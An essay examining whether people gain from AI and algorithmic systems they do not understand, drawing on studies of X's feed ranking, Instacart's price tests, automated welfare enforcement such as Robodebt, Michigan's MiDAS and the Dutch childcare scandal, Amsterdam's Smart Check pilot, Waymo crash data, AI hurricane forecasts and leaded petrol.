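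There is better evidence that users misjudge what their feeds promote. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, such as caring or tradition, with the values that a language model detected in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. Users thought the algorithm slightly favoured their values. Democrats' perceptions implied a correlation of 0.03 when the actual one was −0.23, and Republicans' implied 0.16 when it was −0.04. When the study was repeated, the actual correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

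Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to disagree. An algorithm that learns from these replies would show people more posts they disagree with. This is plausible, but the data on what people did with the posts came from only 149 participants, and nobody has yet tested the explanation in an experiment.

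### Does X profit from the posts people dislike?

Ranking as a whole does seem profitable. In Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment, moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on their well-being. This doesn't show that X profits from the angriest posts in particular.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds during the American election campaign. For a week, it moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer such posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than a comparison group with unchanged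 feeds, and those who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things, although a larger study might find a small effect. When asked, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

A much larger experiment found an effect in the same direction on X, but not on Facebook or Reddit. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. The experiment ran on all three platforms at once for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Across all five, hostility between the parties fell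 by only about 0.03 standard deviations. People given the alternatives spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit.

If these results hold more widely, X could have shown people less divisive feeds without losing their attention. Some of the harm from its ranking would then have earned the company nothing, which is a different problem from exploitation and probably easier to fix. Facebook and Reddit would have had to give up a little of their users' time. But participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences with the new rankings, so a feed that is better for politics isn't necessarily more enjoyable. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and they expect hostility would fall further if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone.

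Ranking posts by what people say they want to see also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked users' feeds this way, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer posts from political opponents. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

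Some users understand platforms' incentives. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people. Their reflections suggested that platforms rank by engagement because it benefits the platforms, not because it reflects what users value. This understanding did not give them the power to replace the platforms' objective.

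### Prices that other shoppers cannot see

Online shops may also profit when shoppers don't know what other people pay. The Instacart study gives the best view of how this works, though only 193 shoppers sent Groundwork Collaborative records complete enough to use. Where an item had more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. In Seattle, the same basket from the same Safeway cost some people $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93.

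When Instacart was selling the software to retailers, it had stated openly on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". It also claimed that the software could raise a grocery store's sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. The company's gain depended on learning how shoppers respond to a price, and people who know that others are paying less may not respond normally.

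The shoppers' losses are harder to establish. The campaigners warned that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That figure is 7%, the average gap between basket totals, of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it got the highest prices all year while others got the lowest. Instacart says it assigned prices to customers at random and that most saw the standard price. The study found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart, which fits that account.

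In the study, every shopper at a Safeway in Washington, D.C. saw the same bottle of Heinz ketchup on sale for $4.99. But the "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others, so the same deal looked better to some people than to others. Groundwork Collaborative could not tell why the original prices differed.

Instacart's AI price test lasted only as long as shoppers were unaware of it. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that, when the company ended the test, it promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Telling people only that a company uses their data may have less effect. New York requires many companies to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but they don't have to disclose which data it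 used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

### When personalised prices help

Charging people different prices can benefit those with less money. Suppose a product costs £3 to make, and one shopper would pay up to £10 for it while a poorer one would pay up to £6. If the seller must charge both the same price, it makes the most profit at £10, earning £7 from the richer shopper while the poorer one goes without. If it can offer the poorer shopper a price of £5, she pays £1 less than the product is worth to her, the seller makes another £2, and the richer shopper is no worse off.

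The result changes if the product costs only £1 to make. The best single price is then £6, and both shoppers buy. A seller that knows what each would pay can keep charging the poorer shopper £6 and raise the richer one's price to £10. The poorer shopper gains nothing, and the richer one loses £4.

More accurate predictions can help or harm buyers, depending on whether the seller can change the price. *Targeted Advertising as an Implicit Recommendation and Personal Data Opt-Out* (2023) models a market where people see ads for products that don't suit them even when the firm's predictions are perfect. If the price is fixed, consumers can still benefit from better predictions, because the firm gets better at finding people the product suits. When the firm can set the price, better predictions lead it to charge more, and consumers end up worse off. Competition might prevent this, since rivals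 could use the same data to offer discounts to each other's customers.

The advertising industry makes a broader case for using personal data. It contends that regulating targeted ads would harm consumers as well as advertisers and make free products less available, as Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti explain in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*. If that is right, people who could not afford to pay for search engines, maps or email would lose the most. But the industry would also lose money from such rules, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

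The claim that poorer people would pay less also assumes that sellers charge according to what people can afford. They may instead charge according to how easily a customer could shop elsewhere. Instacart's documents describe tools for targeting offers by how close a customer is to a competing store. A shopper with a car and three supermarkets nearby might get a discount that a shopper with no car and only one shop nearby does not. To find out, researchers would need to compare the prices people on different incomes are charged with estimates of what they would have paid under a single price. The Instacart study can't settle the question because the prices it recorded did not vary with income.

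## What happened when governments automated decisions that people could not contest?

Someone who lives on a state benefit can't switch to another provider, as a shopper can if she suspects an app of overcharging her. The agency that pays the benefit can also stop it, demand money back and take that money out of the recipient's tax refund. During the 2010s, agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used software to look for people they had overpaid, and wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, and tested it before relying on it.

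### Robodebt: a false debt from simple division

Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the usual sense. It compared the income that people on benefits reported to the welfare agency with the wages that employers reported to the tax office. People reported their income each fortnight because that fortnight's payment depended on it, but the tax office held their wages as a total for a longer period. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread a year's wages evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported for a fortnight, the agency asked them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded money back.

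Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports this. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
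| Wages she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Wages after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wages | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Thirteen fortnights at A$450 make a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10% penalty the agency could add, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her apparent wages from July to December, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed nothing then. If the agency had averaged her wages over only the months she worked, no debt would have appeared, but the period in its records did not always match the time a person had worked.

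The calculation would have been right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight and hid it. But the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis of official data by the social policy professor Peter Whiteford, who found that almost nobody who earned money while on benefits had completely stable earnings. Deanna Amato, whose case Austaxpolicy describes, had worked full-time for half of a financial year and then become a student, much like the woman in the example. She said it was "really obvious" that the agency had averaged her wages over the whole year.

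In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a settlement with the victims, Murphy (2021) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

These people could see a gross income figure and the period it supposedly covered. They had to show what they had actually earned, sometimes five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep the evidence. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which reproduces parts of the official inquiry's 2023 report, includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff could not check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

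The social services department had advised that this use of averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Public criticism grew at the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. A senior official misled the Ombudsman's office, which concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. Robodebt ended only after Amato brought a test case in 2019 and the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law.

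Taxpayers paid for most of the repayments and compensation. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total at A$2.4 billion, including a later settlement of A$475 million that still needed court approval. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the system was unlawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had more evidence, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading others about the scheme. It cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court.

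### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. Government Technology reports that MiDAS operated without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, on cases going back to 2007. In that time it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state and the US Department of Labor later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

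Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the unemployment agency had failed to give some people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. That figure alone is a poor measure of the system's accuracy, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But the agency also reviewed more than 62,000 penalties that nobody had appealed, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that it reversed about 44,000 of them. An appeal would probably have helped tens of thousands of people who never made one.

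The audits, a federal lawsuit and pressure from a congressman exposed the errors. The agency had stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but it took two more years to finish reviewing the old ones and begin refunding $20.8 million. According to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, the money came partly from the state's unemployment trust fund and partly from a fund that holds the penalties and interest the state collects. The penalty fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which the association links to MiDAS.

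### The Netherlands: a hidden score and a harsh rule

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a model to calculate how likely recipients were to be committing fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the model disproportionately marked parents without Dutch nationality as high-risk. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the costs.

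The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials asked parents for more evidence but refused to say which information was wrong or missing. Parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not find out anything meaningful about the model, including whether it existed.

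The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had helped leave parents powerless, as Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports. The government resigned the following month.

Families had suffered serious harm by then. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families in total, though this figure may include children who would have been removed even without the debts.

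Compensation has also been slow and inaccurate, and eight years after the scandal broke the state still had trouble identifying the victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry, despite officials' warnings, had paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Those payments total at least €600 million.

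### Amsterdam: an open system that failed its test

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications for errors. Caseworkers had been doing this by hand, and more than half of the investigations that followed found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the city chose a type of model that lets people trace a score back to the information behind it. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, and staff made the final decision.

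Applicants' representatives could see far more than the Dutch parents could. The city listed Smart Check in a public register, later gave journalists several versions of the model, and consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables. In March 2022, the council called for the project to end, writing that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

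To test for bias, the city first had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model that show why this is difficult:

| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

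Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation, so the model looked biased against them. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so by that measure the model looked biased against Dutch applicants. If one group does make more errors in its applications, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

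The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. To correct the bias, it retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made serious errors and more weight to such cases among Western applicants. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Investigations went up instead of down, and the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

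Raising the threshold might have prevented the excess investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model had learned from a sample with an unusually high share of suspicious cases. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The project's manager wanted perhaps another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that Smart Check discriminated. He later told the city council that he would have found such a biased system very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. Some applicants went through needless investigations during the pilot, but the city found the problem within months.

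### Did people lack understanding or power?

Robodebt's victims mostly lacked power rather than understanding. Anyone who can divide by 26 can understand the rule, and Amato saw at once what was wrong with her debt. People also won individual appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous tribunal decisions against averaging while the scheme was running. A person who won could escape her own debt, but the agency kept using the same calculation on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important tribunal decisions of this kind and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

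Secrecy still mattered in Australia, but officials hid the legal advice rather than the arithmetic. This weakened delegated control more than individual control, because the Ombudsman needed to know that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging, even if it understood the method.

In the Dutch case, people lacked both understanding and power. Parents who did not know a model had scored them could hardly complain that it discriminated against foreigners, and journalists who did not know about the model could not investigate it. Publishing the model would have helped with this, but it would not have changed the rule that treated a mistake on a form as fraud, or made officials say which document was missing.

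Governments have a reason to keep some of this secret, because people who know exactly what triggers a check can avoid triggering it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives a similar reason for withholding some of the criteria in a model it is testing. The model selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Staff will make the decisions, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research that only 21% of these reviews find a payment error. Secrecy is much easier to defend when a fraud check does little harm to an honest claimant than when she may lose her income and have to guess why.

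Amsterdam had no such secrecy, but the people affected still could not stop the project. The city listened to the Participation Council's detailed suggestions but overruled its main objection. Smart Check ended because its errors were measured and a politician expected to answer for them. This did not require most applicants to understand anything about the model. Step 2 of the argument is therefore too strong as a claim about the whole public. Robodebt also shows that understanding is not enough for control.

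### Who bears the harm?

The harm falls mainly on people who depend on the service. A family that relies on a benefit to pay the rent cannot wait a year for an appeal. Murphy noted that many of the Australians affected were vulnerable, poorly equipped to challenge a debt and unable to repay it. Community Legal Centres Australia added that some could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. The agency was supposed to exempt or help vulnerable people, but the markers on their files often lapsed.

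Robodebt's calculation also singled out people with insecure work. A salaried employee's pay each fortnight would have matched her average, but a casual worker's would not if she was busy at Christmas and had no work in February. In the Netherlands, the model's use of nationality similarly singled out migrants.

Challenging a decision takes time, records and often a lawyer. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who campaigns for people on low incomes, argues in *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* that poor people cannot afford lawyers and that free legal aid cannot meet the demand. His organisation estimates that AI helps decide some key part of life for 92 million low-income Americans. That figure includes everyone the systems reach, whether or not they are harmed.

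The difficulty of challenging a decision matters more when the agency reverses the burden of proof. Before Robodebt, staff contacted recipients and employers to check whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the agency treated a discrepancy as a debt unless the recipient could explain it. This saves an agency work, because it can send thousands of demands and leave the checking to people who may not have the records. Recipients who don't reply then appear to owe the money, although the letter may simply have gone to an old address.

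Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, drawing on the Guardian, reports that in 2025 the British tax authority stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents in a campaign against fraud. It was wrong to do so in 17,048 cases, or 72%. Just over 1,100 parents were found to be ineligible, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. One parent lost the benefit after going abroad to collect a husband's remains, because nobody had updated the record of the return journey.

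### Do human caseworkers do better?

Caseworkers also make mistakes and discriminate. When Amsterdam tested its staff's decisions, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that Smart Check wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to a process it knew was biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks in the Pulitzer Center's article why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

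Comparisons of automated decisions with those involving staff are scarce and rough. In Michigan, staff had some involvement in about 28,000 of the fraud cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed about half of these and reversed 44% of those, compared with 93% for the cases that the computer had handled alone. Human involvement seems to have helped, but the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and the error rate with staff involved was still high. Accounts of Amsterdam's pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as Smart Check, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced their screening, which would rule out a direct comparison.

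De Liban replies that software is more dangerous because a faulty system can affect millions of people, while a biased caseworker may affect a few hundred. This is a good reason to test software before using it, but staff who all follow the same bad instructions can also do harm on a large scale. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance, and pursued some of them for debt, because its guidance was flawed, according to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The department expects to review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected.

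Software can make such errors easier to count. In New Zealand in 2026, a law requiring people to reconfirm their circumstances swamped officials with paperwork, and some people wrongly lost their benefits while their forms waited to be processed. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the ministry could not say how many, because the information was spread across individual files. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace their screening. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

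## Have most people benefited from technologies they did not understand?

Few people could explain how a vaccine trains the immune system, what keeps an aircraft in the air, or how a power grid matches supply to demand, yet billions benefit from all three. This is probably the best objection to the argument that people who don't understand AI are unlikely to gain from it. But it only counts against the claim that few people will gain anything. A few people could still take most of the gains from a technology that helps everyone.

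### People cannot explain zips either

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the method. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

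Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This supports the objection, because someone doing up a coat needs to know how to use the fastener, not how it works.

The illusion seems to extend to AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

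Keil (2010) points out in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists' understanding may not be so different from the public's. Science works anyway, because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand.

### When it makes sense to rely on experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it can be rational to rely on other people's understanding. A passenger may believe that her aircraft is safe even though she has not inspected it, could not judge an inspection, and might not follow an engineer's explanation. Her belief can still be rational if she has good reason to think that the engineers have done the necessary work, although this is evidence about the engineers rather than the aircraft. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

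Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 47 rare particle events in an experiment that no one person could have carried out. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig does allow that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, is covering for colleagues or has a stake in the answer. Bias matters less between experts because they can detect it by testing each other's arguments, while a layperson has only the expert's word.

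This exception covers a lot of everyday AI. The people who know most about X's feed work for X, and those who know most about a bank's credit model work for the bank or its supplier. A user can reasonably believe what they say about how the system works but doubt their claim that it is good for her. She needs experts with nothing to gain from the answer, and she can't get them by studying more.

### Driverless taxis

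Some AI systems already seem to benefit people who could not explain them. Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 and had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found much the same. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes that injured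 someone was 81% lower. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

Jacobs explains some limits of the comparison in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The human average includes people driving drunk or half asleep, so the figures do not show that Waymo's cars crash less often than an attentive driver. Waymo's cars also keep mostly to slower streets. For the public as a whole, the average driver is probably the right comparison, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and an ordinary taxi might prefer a comparison with a sober professional.

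### Hurricane forecasts

Even experts do not fully understand the AI used to forecast hurricanes. Traditional models use equations for the physics of the atmosphere, whereas Google DeepMind's model uses patterns in past weather. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), two hurricane specialists said they don't know why the DeepMind model gets a forecast right, and one admitted that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

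They rely on it because of its record. DeepMind's own paper, published in *Nature* in August 2026, found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In an outside analysis, James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, found that the model beat all the other computer models at predicting storms' paths and strength over the whole 2025 season, according to Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (2025).

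This stretches Hardwig's account a little. A resident who trusts the forecast relies on the forecaster, but the forecaster relies on a track record rather than an understanding of why the storm will turn. A track record is still a good reason to believe a forecast, though probably a weaker one when a storm behaves unlike those in the data. Kieu (2026) argues in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* that AI struggles with storms that strengthen suddenly because detailed measurements over the open ocean are scarce. DeepMind's model did give forecasters about three days' warning that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before it hit Jamaica in 2025, but that is only one storm. Forecasters still compare several models and make the final decision themselves.

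### What the successes have in common

Vaccines, aircraft, power grids, driverless taxis and hurricane forecasts mostly share five conditions:

- People can see failures. A crash or a missed landfall is hard to hide.
- Someone is liable. An airline or a taxi company has to answer for a crash.
- Independent bodies test the product. The Hurricane Center tried out AI models with its partners before using them for real forecasts, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).
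- Users can leave. A nervous passenger can take a different taxi, and a forecaster can favour a different model.
- The provider gains when users do. Waymo would lose customers if its cars kept crashing.

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company could show that they handle such hazards safely. The ban protected passengers whether or not they understood the software or had heard about the incidents.

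Not every success meets all five conditions. Most households can't choose another power grid, and a family harmed by a bad forecast has little hope of suing. American law largely shields vaccine makers from lawsuits, and a public fund compensates injured people instead. One condition can apparently make up for the lack of another. Visible failures and independent tests seem the hardest to do without, because regulators, courts and customers all need to know that something has gone wrong.

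### Leaded petrol

Vaccines and aircraft are convenient examples because they turned out well. Leaded petrol was also used almost everywhere, and few drivers could have explained what the lead did. In December 1921, General Motors researchers added a lead compound to fuel, and their test engine immediately ran more quietly and powerfully. The company rushed the fuel to market despite lead's known health risks, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021).

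*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children. Their blood lead had been above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the official level of concern in 2015. The estimates use blood tests of 11,616 young children from 1976 onwards, and sales of leaded petrol for earlier years. Based on earlier research on lead and IQ, the average loss was 2.6 IQ points per person, and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source from the 1940s until the late 1980s.

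Nobody can see a loss of three IQ points in a single child. The harm shows up only when researchers compare large groups, so the first condition failed for most victims. It did hold for refinery workers in 1924, when accidents left some dying in violent delirium and sales stopped for a time.

Independent testing then failed too. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the 1920s controversy, describes pressure on health officials and scientists to play down the danger. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, the industry funded scientists willing to support it, and executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. Scientific, court and regulatory challenges had no influence for fifty years.

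Leaded gasoline made drivers' engines run better, and the company that sold it profited, so both gained. But the children who breathed the fumes were not customers. They couldn't opt out, and they could hardly have traced their losses to a company and sued. Specialists knew of the danger from the start, so public ignorance of chemistry was not the main problem. Independent research eventually showed enough harm to support an international phase-out, without most drivers learning what lead does to the brain.

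### A credit score, a ranked feed and a chatbot

Everyday AI meets these conditions unevenly. The entries below are rough judgements, and they would differ from one country to another.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | Leaded petrol | Credit score | Ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can see failures | Yes | Rarely | Only bad loans | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Someone is liable | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Hardly | Unsettled |
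| Independent bodies test it | Yes | Not for decades | Partly | After launch | Partly |
| Users can leave | Yes | Not those who breathed it | No | Yes, at some cost | Yes |
| The provider gains when users do | Yes | Drivers only | Partly | Partly | Mostly |

Credit scores work worst for the people who are refused loans. A lender finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but never learns that someone it refused would have repaid. It therefore notices the errors that cost it money, but if an applicant is refused because a stranger's loan is on her file, the mistake stays hidden unless she finds it. The lender loses some interest when it refuses a good borrower, but probably too little to make it search for such mistakes. The applicant can't take her business away from the credit bureau either, because the bureau's customer is the lender.

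The difficulty with a ranked feed is closer to that of leaded petrol. Gauthier and colleagues found a political shift too small for any user to notice in herself. A change of opinion is not an injury like lead poisoning, and some users may welcome it. But if a feed did cause slow, widespread harm, its users would not find out by watching individuals, and perhaps the company wouldn't either. Users can leave, but few will do so because of an effect they haven't noticed.

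Chatbots come out best of the three. Users can compare several of them and soon notice a recipe that doesn't work, but they are much worse at noticing an explanation that teaches them nothing. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 people two learning tasks with different versions of an AI assistant. People felt they understood a lot after using the standard chatbot, but they learned the least from it. They learned the most from a version that gave guided hints. Someone who chose between the two by how well informed they felt might well choose the one that taught them less.

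AI answers that merely sound right resemble the "glossy" products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, whose faults take a long time to show. A company can sell subscriptions to such answers, at least until users find out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accepts that people can benefit from AI output that professionals have checked, as patients benefit from drugs whose mechanisms they don't know. But it adds that generative AI, unlike a human expert, feels no discomfort when someone exposes its errors. The company behind the AI can still be embarrassed, but only by errors that somebody catches.

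### Is AI too different for the comparison?

Aircraft may still not be a good guide to AI, because AI can adapt to each user, change after approval and act on its own.

Harm is harder to find when a technology adapts to each user. Aircraft of the same model fly in much the same way whoever is on board, but no two people see the same feed. Suppose a feed makes 2% of its users half a standard deviation more anxious and has no effect on the rest. Average anxiety rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, which an experiment with 5,000 people would almost certainly miss. Medicines also harm some people and not others, but they aren't targeted at the patients who will be slowest to notice side effects, whereas the platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model targets customers in this way. This difference matters for feeds and online shops, but hardly applies to a driverless taxi, which presumably brakes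 in the same way for every passenger.

Change after approval is a problem even for Waymo. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the company's software and vehicles change constantly, so the current technology may differ from the technology that drove many of the miles. The data in the IIHS study end in 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. Changes also don't always work. Waymo made corrections after freeway incidents in May 2026 and brought the rides back from late July, but its cars again entered closed construction zones.

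Testing could keep up better than it does. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that pace, its cars cover the 50 million miles of the IIHS study in about three and a half months, so researchers could repeat the comparison several times a year. Comparing deaths would take far longer because they are much rarer than other crashes. The more immediate obstacle is poor data, because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those competitors' crash rates per mile. This difference from aircraft is serious, but better reporting rules would reduce it.

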